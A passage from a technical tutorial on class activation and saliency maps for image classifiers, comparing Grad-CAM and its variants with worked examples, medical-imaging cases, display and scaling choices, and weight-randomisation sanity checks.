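Step 3 gives a whole feature map one weight, even if the pattern it detects supports the class in one place and counts against it in another. Suppose a feature map and its gradients are

A = [[4, 0], [0, 2]]
gradients = [[−1, 1], [1, 1]].

The average gradient is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by 0.5 and gets [[2, 0], [0, 1]], which peaks at the top left. But the gradient in that cell is −1, so a stronger activation there would lower the class score.

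HiResCAM, the method Draelos and Carin propose, skips the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

map = ReLU(Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ ⊙ Aₖ),

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. The products here are [[−4, 0], [0, 2]], and ReLU leaves [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. The peak is now at the bottom right, the only cell that supports the class.

If a single linear layer follows the feature maps, its weights are the gradients, and the products of gradient and activation are the terms the network sums to get the score. This feature map contributes −4 + 2 = −2 to that sum. Draelos and Carin use this relationship between the products and the score to prove that HiResCAM marks only cells that raised the score, if the network ends in one fully connected layer and the method is applied to the last convolutional layer. The proof doesn't hold for networks with several fully connected layers. HiResCAM is then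 gradient times input applied to feature maps, and it can miss evidence wherever a later ReLU has made the gradient zero.

The failure can't occur where average pooling comes directly after the chosen layer, because all the gradients within a feature map are then equal. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same map for the final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, apart from scale and CAM's negative values. Draelos and Carin had to build versions of a ResNet and a DenseNet without the pooling to compare the methods. The failure can occur in networks such as VGG, whose fully connected layers can treat each position differently, and in the earlier layers of any network.

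Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. They trained a VGG-like network whose first fully connected layer received no input from the lower nine of the fourteen rows in the last feature maps, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, could not affect the score. The network still had a top-five accuracy of 87 per cent. On images containing two objects of the same class, one of them in the unused part, Grad-CAM highlighted much of that part too. The gradients in the unused rows of the feature maps are zero, but Grad-CAM's average also includes the rows above, so the weight isn't zero and any activity in the unused rows appears in the map. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so those rows are zero in its map.

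They also proved a version of this for a small network with random weights and a single linear layer. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including the half the network ignores. The proof covers only untrained networks, so the result from the trained VGG matters more.

In medical images, the error can make the map highlight the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same network and scan. They picked these scans to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

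People may well prefer the less accurate of two maps. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps of everyday objects and collected 3,750 answers. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8 per cent against 29.1 for the other method. The overlap was higher because Grad-CAM's highlight spread beyond the cells the network had used. That spread helps to outline a dog, but it misleads viewers about why the network answered "dog".

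### Four variants and their costs

Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Eigen-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM each change a different step of Grad-CAM, but all four are still limited to one weight per feature map.

| Method | Source of each feature map's weight | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
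| Score-CAM | Score when the feature map masks the image | 1 forward per feature map, plus 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations | 1 forward |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Average gradient, then a pixel-level map on top | 1 forward, 2 backward |

#### Grad-CAM++

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) wanted maps that cover every object of a class in full. In their example, three 80-cell feature maps detect parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps by 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost disappears from the final map even though each of its cells matters as much as any other.

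Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient before adding them up. For a score S that has passed through an exponential function, the coefficient in common software simplifies to

1 / (2 + gradient × sum of the feature map).

The three weights in the example become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together.

In a real network, the coefficients hardly vary. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the product in the denominator was usually small compared with 2. The coefficients ran from about 0.48 to 0.53 for one image in a VGG network, and clustered around one half across 10,000 images. With coefficients this uniform, the method does little more than average the positive gradients. When the denominator is close to zero, the coefficient becomes very large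 in magnitude, and the most extreme value they found was about −1.4 million. They also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature maps.

Lerma and Lucas compared the methods by darkening the parts of each image that a map left unmarked and recording the network's probability for the correct class. Across 4,219 images, the geometric mean of this probability was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ maps as with Grad-CAM maps. Using only positive gradients in Grad-CAM made it 1.16 times as high as with standard Grad-CAM, so most of the improvement came from dropping the negative gradients. The improvement may be partly due to larger highlighted regions, which leave more of the image visible.

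Dropping negative gradients makes the averaging failure worse. In the example with gradients [[−1, 1], [1, 1]], the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the map becomes [[3, 0], [0, 1.5]], so the top-left cell, which counts against the class, is even brighter. Grad-CAM++ is therefore reasonable for finding several objects of one class, but poor for finding out whether a region helped or hurt a prediction.

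#### Score-CAM

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the places where the feature map is active stay bright. It then runs this masked image through the network and sets the feature map's weight by comparing the class's score with its score for a baseline image. The weighted sum and ReLU that follow are the same as in Grad-CAM.

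Score-CAM addresses cases in which a large gradient does not mean a large effect on the class score. In one image, Grad-CAM gave three feature maps weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but masking the image with the first map raised the score least. Score-CAM instead masks the image with each map and uses the effect on the score to set that map's weight. In the Score-CAM paper's test on 2,000 images, each method's saliency map determined which half of the image was kept. The probability of the class fell by an average of 31.5 per cent with Score-CAM and 47.8 per cent with Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favours Score-CAM, because it resembles the masking that Score-CAM uses to choose its weights.

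Score-CAM needs 2,048 extra forward passes to make one map for a ResNet-50. On a smaller network, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.5 seconds per image for Score-CAM and 0.9 seconds for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM's masked images are also unlike the training data, so a score may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing.

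Score-CAM still gives each feature map a single weight. If the feature map [[4, 0], [0, 2]] masks an image, the top-left corner stays brightest. That corner is evidence against the class, so the feature map would probably get a small weight, which would also dim the supporting evidence at the bottom right.

#### Eigen-CAM

*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses neither gradients nor a class score. It arranges the last layer's activations as a table, with one row per cell and one column per feature map, and finds the combination of feature maps that accounts for the most activity, called the first principal component. The resulting map shows how strongly each cell expresses this component, and it often highlights the most prominent object in the picture.

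Eigen-CAM produces only one map per image, whatever class the user asks about. On a chest radiograph, "pneumothorax" and "enlarged heart" would get identical maps. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also objects that Eigen-CAM does not reflect contribution to the class prediction.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count this independence as a strength. When they altered images imperceptibly so that a VGG network misclassified them, Eigen-CAM's maps hardly changed. This stability is helpful for locating an object but a serious fault for explaining the prediction, because the map did not reflect the change in prediction. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the weights of a network's final classifier with random ones and found a correlation of 1.000 between Eigen-CAM's maps before and after. Eigen-CAM can show what dominates the last feature maps, but a caption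 should not present its map as the reason for a diagnosis.

#### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The result keeps the fine lines from guided backpropagation only in the region that Grad-CAM highlights. For the class "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map that showed the cat's stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog. Crowd workers also identified the object correctly more often from such maps than from guided backpropagation alone.

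Guided Grad-CAM can't establish that the stripes are why the network answered "tiger cat" rather than just "cat", even though they look like an explanation. Draelos and Carin note that the method, like guided backpropagation alone, still produces convincing pictures when the network's weights are random. Only the coarse region depends strongly on the class. The sharp detail inside it may simply be the edges in that part of the photograph, so a plain Grad-CAM overlay is less misleading.

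### Current work on small targets and averaging

Ten years after Grad-CAM appeared, researchers are still trying to improve its averaging step. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (November 2026) argues that averaging produces coarse maps that miss small or low-contrast features, and that Grad-CAM++ is still sensitive to noisy gradients. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' proposed method, SVD-Fusion CAM, changes both the weighting and the grid size.

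To weight the feature maps, SVD-Fusion CAM puts the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM would replace every column with its average, which assumes that a feature map matters equally everywhere. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into simple patterns ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. It rebuilds the table from the strongest one to three patterns and multiplies the rebuilt gradients by the feature maps cell by cell. Keeping every pattern would give HiResCAM. With only one feature map, a single pattern reproduces all the gradients, so the earlier example again gives [[0, 0], [0, 2]].

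Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern always approximates the gradients at least as well as Grad-CAM's average does. This is a sound argument against averaging, but it doesn't justify dropping the weaker patterns, since HiResCAM avoids averaging and keeps the gradients exactly. In their images, the strongest pattern accounted for only 30 to 35 per cent of the gradient table, measured by squared values, and the first five for 63 to 69 per cent. The method discards much of the gradient to get a more concentrated map.

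Better weights can't help when a target is smaller than a cell. A target that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρ × Z cells. Interpolation places the map's brightest point at the centre of a cell, so that point misses a small target lying between centres. A target two cells wide and two cells high always contains a centre, which suggests a minimum target size of about four cells. On the 7 by 7 grid of a ResNet-50, four cells are 8 per cent of the image, or a square 10 centimetres across on the 35-centimetre radiograph. A lung nodule 2 centimetres wide covers less than a fifth of one cell.

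SVD-Fusion CAM therefore adds a map from an earlier layer with a finer grid. The table shows the percentage of images in which each map's brightest point fell inside the target. The 859 brain scans included three types of tumour. The pituitary tumours covered an average of 1.4 per cent of the image, or 0.9 cells of the 8 by 8 grid.

| Method | All brain tumours | Pituitary tumours | Everyday objects |
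|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 1.3 | 89.0 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4 | 5.7 | 91.4 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer only | 25.8 | 7.3 | 91.2 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3 | 27.7 | 94.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the finer grid, but some depends on the weighting. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined the same two layers using one weight per feature map, the result for brain tumours fell from 20.5 to 18.7 per cent. The second layer helped less with larger targets. On everyday objects, the single layer began to do better on the other measures of fit once a target covered more than about 3.3 to 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four. The whole method took 3 per cent longer than Grad-CAM.

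The classifier was 97.9 per cent accurate, but even the best map had its brightest point outside the tumour in more than half of the scans. Tumour size explains only part of this. Gliomas and meningiomas, the other two types, occupied similar numbers of cells (2.5 and 3.0), but the brightest point fell inside 75 per cent of the meningiomas and only 24 per cent of the gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise gliomas partly by the swelling around them, which the tumour outlines exclude. If so, some of the highlights outside the tumour correctly show what the network used.

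Their other tests give little reason to think the new maps are more faithful than HiResCAM's. When they restored pixels in the order a map ranked them, the two-layer version did about as well as HiResCAM on both sets of images. When they removed pixels from the brain scans in that order, it did worse than HiResCAM, which they attribute to the unnatural images that removal creates. They tested only two networks, both EfficientNets. For now, SVD-Fusion CAM looks most useful for pointing to small targets, and HiResCAM remains the simpler choice for a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

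## Choosing the score, the layer and the display

Once the network, image and method are fixed, a developer still has to choose which output to explain, which layer to use and how to turn the values into colours. Each choice can move the highlight or change how strong it looks, and software often makes them by default.

### Class score or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM on the class score, before softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found software that uses the probability instead. The maps can differ because softmax makes each probability depend on every class's score. If pᵢ is the probability of class i and zᵢ its score, the gradient of the probability of class a is

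∂pₐ/∂x = pₐ Σᵢ pᵢ (∂zₐ/∂x − ∂zᵢ/∂x).

Each bracket compares class a with another class, so evidence that raises every class's score equally cancels out. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves that a Grad-CAM map of the probability is likewise a weighted sum of differences between class maps.

Class scores contain an arbitrary part, which is a reason to use the gradient of the probability instead. Adding 5x₁ to every class score, where x₁ is one input value, changes no probability but raises every score's gradient for x₁ by 5. Two networks that always give the same probabilities can therefore have different class-score maps. However, the probability's gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident. With two classes, it equals the difference between the score gradients multiplied by p(1 − p), a factor that falls from 0.25 at a probability of 50 per cent to 0.001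 at 99.9 per cent.

Lerma and Lucas recommend the class score for Grad-CAM and the probability for Integrated Gradients, which also collects gradients from points where the probability is still changing. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse in networks trained to respond to a planted trigger, where CAM methods did better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better with class scores. Neither paper settles which to use, since Lerma and Lucas argue mainly from the mathematics and the benchmark tests one artificial kind of evidence.

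The choice between score and probability matters much less for a chest network with a separate sigmoid for each finding. The gradient of the probability is then the gradient of the score multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same everywhere in the image, so plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps keep the same pattern and change only in size.

### Which class to map

Most software computes the map for the predicted class. When the correct label is known, as in testing, a developer can also compute one for the true class. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for images that a VGG network had misclassified, and found that some apparently unreasonable predictions had understandable causes.

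Rudin's near-identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" show why displaying the map for one class is not enough. The husky map would pass as a good explanation if seen alone. Rudin criticises showing only the correct class's map, because the maps could be identical for every class even if the network were always wrong.

A developer should therefore map the runner-up class as well, on the same colour scale. Cai also maps the least likely class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, that class was "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, and a good map for it should not focus on either animal. If a network has only two classes, the runner-up is the other one. In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (2025), Pe, Famiglini and colleagues mapped both "fracture" and "absence of fracture" on spinal X-rays and found that the two highlighted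 regions did not overlap.

Maps for two similar bird species may well look alike because the birds share features that raise both scores. Suppose a bird's body adds 4 to the scores of both species, while its wing adds 2 to the first and nothing to the second. The first species' map is brightest on the body, but only the wing distinguishes the two species. *Finer-CAM* (2025) maps the difference between the two class scores, which gives 0 for the body and 2 for the wing. The user can adjust how much of the second score to subtract, or combine comparisons with several similar classes. A difference map leaves out whatever the classes share, so its caption has to name both classes.

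### Last layer or an earlier one

In a ResNet-50, moving back one stage from the last layer replaces the 7 by 7 grid with a 14 by 14 one, so each cell spans 2.5 centimetres of the radiograph instead of 5. The finer grid can separate structures that share a coarse cell, but its feature maps are less specific to one class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located a named animal less well at earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but changed sharply where the grid size did. Grad-CAM's averaging can also fail at these earlier layers, even in a ResNet.

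The resolution of the last convolutional layer varies between networks. In VGG it is relatively fine, with 14 by 14 cells for a 224-pixel image, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the map could still miss thin objects such as bicycles.

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, tested whether finer maps help doctors. They trained a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, to detect fractures in cropped X-rays of the spine. Eight spine surgeons and eight musculoskeletal radiologists then diagnosed 18 X-rays, each shown with the network's answer and a Grad-CAM map. Nine maps came from the last layer and nine from the layer before it, which gives finer maps.

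The doctors' accuracy was 4.1 percentage points higher with the finer maps. It was 13.4 points higher when the network predicted a fracture and 5.9 points lower when it predicted none, though the drop could be due to chance. Doctors with more than five years' experience gained 6.9 points. The finer maps did not improve accuracy on difficult cases.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. With nine X-rays per layer, 4.1 points is about one extra correct diagnosis for every three doctors. The doctors also saw the two layers' maps on different X-rays, although they rated the sets as similarly difficult. The statistics are also a problem, because the published 95 per cent interval for the overall gain, 4.5 to 5.9 points, excludes the observed 4.1.

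Finer maps may help locate a particular landmark. In one case, the finer map marked a bend at the front of a fractured vertebra, while the coarser map mainly marked a part of the bone that this type of fracture does not involve. But finer maps don't generally cover more of the fracture. On X-rays from the same collection, Pe and colleagues found that the coarser last-layer maps covered 26.8 per cent of the area radiologists marked, while the finer maps covered 4.7 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to try both layers on their own task.

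### The baseline image

For Integrated Gradients, changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a pixel's attribution. Suppose a pixel inside the air of a pneumothorax has a brightness of 0.1, and darker pixels raise the pneumothorax score, with an average gradient of −10 along the path. With a black baseline, the attribution is (0.1 − 0) × (−10) = −1, which counts slightly against a pneumothorax. With a white baseline and the same average gradient, it is (0.1 − 1) × (−10) = 9. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines, since the pixel is a little brighter than black and much darker than white.

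If the software subtracts the average brightness before passing the image to the network, a baseline of zeros is a mid-grey image rather than a black one, and mid-grey tissue disappears from the map. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) points out that no single measure of quality exists for tuning such settings automatically. A practical check is to make the map once with a black baseline and once with a white one, and to distrust any highlight that appears in only one of them.

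### Positive values only or both signs

In the earlier pneumothorax example, the four cells of the map had the values [[3, −0.5], [0, −0.5]]. There are several ways to display them:

| Treatment | Displayed values |
|---|---|
| Both signs | [[3, −0.5], [0, −0.5]] |
| Positive values only | [[3, 0], [0, 0]] |
| Absolute values | [[3, 0.5], [0, 0.5]] |
| Stretched from lowest to highest | [[1, 0], [0.14, 0]] |

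Taking absolute values makes evidence against the class look like weak evidence for it. Stretching the colour scale from the lowest value to the highest gives some colour to the bottom-left cell, which contributed nothing.

Dropping the sign does less harm when the aim is only to find a location. When Selvaraju and colleagues used absolute gradients in Grad-CAM, the error rate for boxes drawn around objects fell by 1.5 percentage points, although the maps looked a bit worse. On the backdoor benchmark, gradient methods also did consistently better with absolute values. A map that keeps both signs needs a colour scale that is neutral at zero. In their maps of diseased and damaged barley grains, Tětková and colleagues used red for negative values, white for zero and green for positive values.

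In colour images, the sign can also disappear when software combines the three channels. If a pixel's red, green and blue attributions are 5, −4 and 0, their mean is 0.33, which makes the pixel look unimportant. Taking the largest absolute value gives 5, but loses the information that the red and green attributions have opposite signs.

### Scaling

Raw map values have no fixed range, so software usually divides each map by its own maximum. Suppose a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map for "pneumothorax" peaks at 0.02 on one radiograph and at 8 on another. After the division, both peaks are 1 and appear in full red.

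The second peak is 400 times as high. In this network, Grad-CAM's positive values are the cells' contributions to the class score, so all 49 cells of the first map can add at most 49 × 0.02 = 0.98, while the peak cell of the second map alone adds 8. The network detected almost no evidence for the class in the first radiograph, yet the overlay shows as strong a highlight as the one that marks a lesion.

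A class can have a clear map even when the network gives it almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that a VGG network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent and "boxer", the dog's breed, practically zero. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as a sign of robustness, but a reader who saw only that map would wrongly think the network had predicted "boxer".

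Scaling can also magnify numerical error. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) notes that vanishing gradients can leave a raw map nearly zero everywhere, so the software divides by a number close to zero. Adding a small constant to the divisor prevents this, but a constant that is too large distorts the map.

The remedy is to use one scale for a whole set of maps. Tětková and colleagues divide every map by the 99th percentile of the values across the set, which is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses both a low percentile P₁ and a high percentile P₂ of the whole set, and converts each value u to

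(u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁),

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where an image contains a chosen concept, compared separate and shared scaling on images with and without an added tag. Stretching each map to its own range substantially raised the values on images that had no tag.

A percentile cap hides differences among the highest values in a map. Without a cap, a single pixel at 50 would leave a lesion with values around 1 at only 2 per cent of full colour, the kind of flattening that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns about. But capping a single 224 by 224 map at its 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the same full colour. On the radiograph, those pixels cover as much area as a square 3.5 centimetres wide.

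A shared scale makes sense only for maps from the same network, method, layer and type of score. To compare different methods, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. This is reasonable for a benchmark that compares where the values fall, but a clinician also needs to know their sign and size. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) separates scaling for display from scaling for measurement, and finds the maximum too unstable for measurement.

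### Enlargement, threshold and colours

Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. If one cell has a value of 8 and the next has 0, the colour fades between their centres, which are 32 pixels apart. With a cut-off at 15 per cent of the maximum, the highlight extends 11 pixels into the empty cell, or 1.7 centimetres on the radiograph. Drawing the cells as plain squares looks cruder but shows the map's real resolution.

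The choice of threshold can change the highlighted area several-fold. Suppose one cell of a 7 by 7 map has a value of 8, four have 1.4 and the rest have 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes using a threshold of 15 per cent of the map's maximum, which is 1.2 here and keeps five cells. Pe and colleagues used the mean plus one standard deviation, which is 1.46 and keeps only one. Both thresholds depend on the map's own values, so they highlight something even on a map that peaks at 0.02. A fixed threshold in raw units can leave such a map blank. Selvaraju and colleagues used a fixed threshold with Grad-CAM to reject predicted classes that were absent from the image. In a test that counted both correct rejections and correct locations, Grad-CAM scored 70.6 per cent, against 60.3 per cent for a rival method.

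Colours have no fixed meaning either. In one figure of the Grad-CAM paper, the evidence for a class is red in some panels and blue in others. Famiglini and colleagues compared two colour schemes using separate groups of doctors. One group saw the traditional red-to-blue scale. The other saw maps that were all red if the network predicted a fracture and all blue if it did not, with stronger colour for more important areas. A physician had suggested the second scheme as more intuitive.

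Doctors who saw the traditional colours were more accurate. The reported overall difference was 4.9 percentage points, although the separate figures for the two layers, 8.3 and 5.6, average about 7. Among less experienced doctors the difference was 9.7 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour, because the traditional group read the network's answer as text, while the other group had to infer it from the colour of the map. The safer design is to state the prediction in words and keep the familiar colours for the map.

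### What to write beside a published map

A reader can interpret a map only if its settings appear beside it. For a radiograph, the entries might be:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Pneumothorax, class score 2.3, probability 91 per cent |
| Output explained | Class score, before the sigmoid |
| Comparison class | Fluid around the lung, the next most probable finding, mapped on the same scale |
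| Method and layer | Grad-CAM, last layer of ResNet-50, 7 × 7 cells |
| Baseline | None; for Integrated Gradients, the image used and the number of steps |
| Signs | Positive values only |
| Scale | 0 to 8 for all maps in the set; this map peaks at 3.1 |
| Enlargement | Bilinear, from cells 5 centimetres wide |
| Threshold | No colour below 1.2 |
| Colours | Red for the strongest support, blue for the weakest shown |

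## Checking that the map depends on the trained network and is stable

A saliency map published with all its settings may still look much the same for an untrained network as for the trained one. It may also change when someone alters the image in a way that doesn't affect the prediction. A developer can check for both problems without asking an expert where the highlight should fall.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

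In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same after that, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. For the chest network, the steps would be:

1. Choose a set of radiographs, one finding such as pneumothorax, and fixed settings for the map. Save the trained network's maps.
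2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random values like those a network has before training.
3. Recompute the maps for the same finding and measure how similar each one is to the saved version.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until the whole network is random.

Besides cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues randomised single layers while leaving the rest trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. Their largest network, Inception v3, classifies everyday photographs, and they randomised it in 17 steps.

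The simplest measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders. It is 1 when the orders are the same and about 0 when the maps are unrelated. Dropping the signs before ranking can change the result. If four pixels have the values 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards, the rank correlation is 0.2 with the signs and 1 without them.

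Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps A and B in small windows. From each window's means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it computes

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. To learn what a low score looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared real gradient-based maps with random noise, and the average rank correlation and SSIM were both within 0.002 of zero.

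In the other test by Adebayo and colleagues, the developer shuffles the training labels, so that a radiograph of a healthy lung may carry the label "pneumothorax", and trains a second network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than guessing on new images. If the second network's maps are similar to the original network's, the maps don't reflect the relationship between image and label. The test requires a full training run, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

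### Which methods passed

| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change |
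| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Not described separately |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass, and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Grad-CAM fails because it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation. In their medical example, guided backpropagation maps of a child's radiograph were virtually indistinguishable whether the network had been trained to estimate age from bones or had entirely random weights.

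Whether Grad-CAM passes the test depends partly on how similarity is measured. Under SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, possibly because coarse maps are smooth and mostly empty whatever the weights are.

In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the outline to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the image and the baseline. This factor contains no weights, so randomising the network leaves it unchanged. When they left it out, the maps looked random from the third randomisation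 step onwards, and SSIM was about half as high. They advise developers to look at the map both with and without the factor.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a method whose map changes much more under the test. When only the top layer of a VGG network is random, the map goes almost blank, while gradient times input still shows the bird. The method clearly passes, but passing doesn't establish that the trained network's map marks the right pixels.

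### Edges and reconstructed images

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs, and the two looked strikingly similar, especially when the maps came from guided backpropagation. Because edges often coincide with parts of the object, a viewer can easily mistake highlighted edges for the evidence behind the network's prediction.

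Convolution and ReLU can produce edges by themselves. In an example with a single row of pixels, a filter multiplies the left pixel of each neighbouring pair by −1 and the right pixel by 2. The score is the sum of the filter's outputs after ReLU.

Pixels: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1
Filter outputs: 0.9, 0.9, −0.7, 0.1, 0.1

ReLU switches off only the middle output, where the brightness drops. Each inner pixel belongs to two pairs, so its gradient is normally 2 − 1 = 1. The pixel just before the drop loses the −1, so its gradient is 2, and the pixel just after it loses the 2, so its gradient is −1. The gradients for the four inner pixels are therefore 1, 2, −1 and 1, which mark the edge even though the filter's weights are arbitrary. Any filter marks an edge this way where the edge switches a ReLU on or off.

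In a network with many random filters, these effects cancel out in the plain gradient but not in guided backpropagation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a three-layer convolutional network with random weights. As the number of filters grows, the guided backpropagation map approaches the image itself, whichever class the user selects, while the plain gradient map approaches random noise.

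A patch of two equally bright pixels, (1, 1), shows why. Let the random filters be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Only the first two give a positive output for this patch, so the ReLU zeroes the other two. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals from the layer above, so it combines the first two filters with positive weights. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), a dimmer copy of the patch. In the plain gradient, the signals from above can have either sign. With weights of 1 and −1, the two filters add up to (1, −1), which does not resemble the patch.

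Nie and colleagues found the same behaviour in experiments. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and deconvolution produced noise. Adding max pooling made the deconvolution map recognisable too. Filter size also matters, because a small patch takes fewer filters to reconstruct. When each hidden value received the whole image rather than a small patch, 70,000 hidden values gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

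In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation recovered the fine detail of the whole image, but in a trained one it left out much of the background. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and ReLU removes patches that don't contain them. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers above them, the map hardly changed. Training therefore affects which parts of the image appear in the map, but the layers that combine the evidence into a class score have little influence.

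Nie and colleagues also measured the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 images. This distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. In another test, a slightly altered photograph of a panda led the network to predict "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

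### Does the result depend on the task?

A trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because the image has only one thing to mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises this objection to the original tests. In a picture of a handwritten digit on an empty background, a correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit as well. Similar maps would then not be evidence of a flaw in the method.

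Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right map differs from an outline of everything in the picture. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. The guided backpropagation map of an intact digit differed clearly from the random network's map. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had to identify.

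They also combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77 per cent accuracy. In their examples, its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a ResNet-18 with random weights, and from one trained to recognise everyday objects but not for this task, highlighted both pictures.

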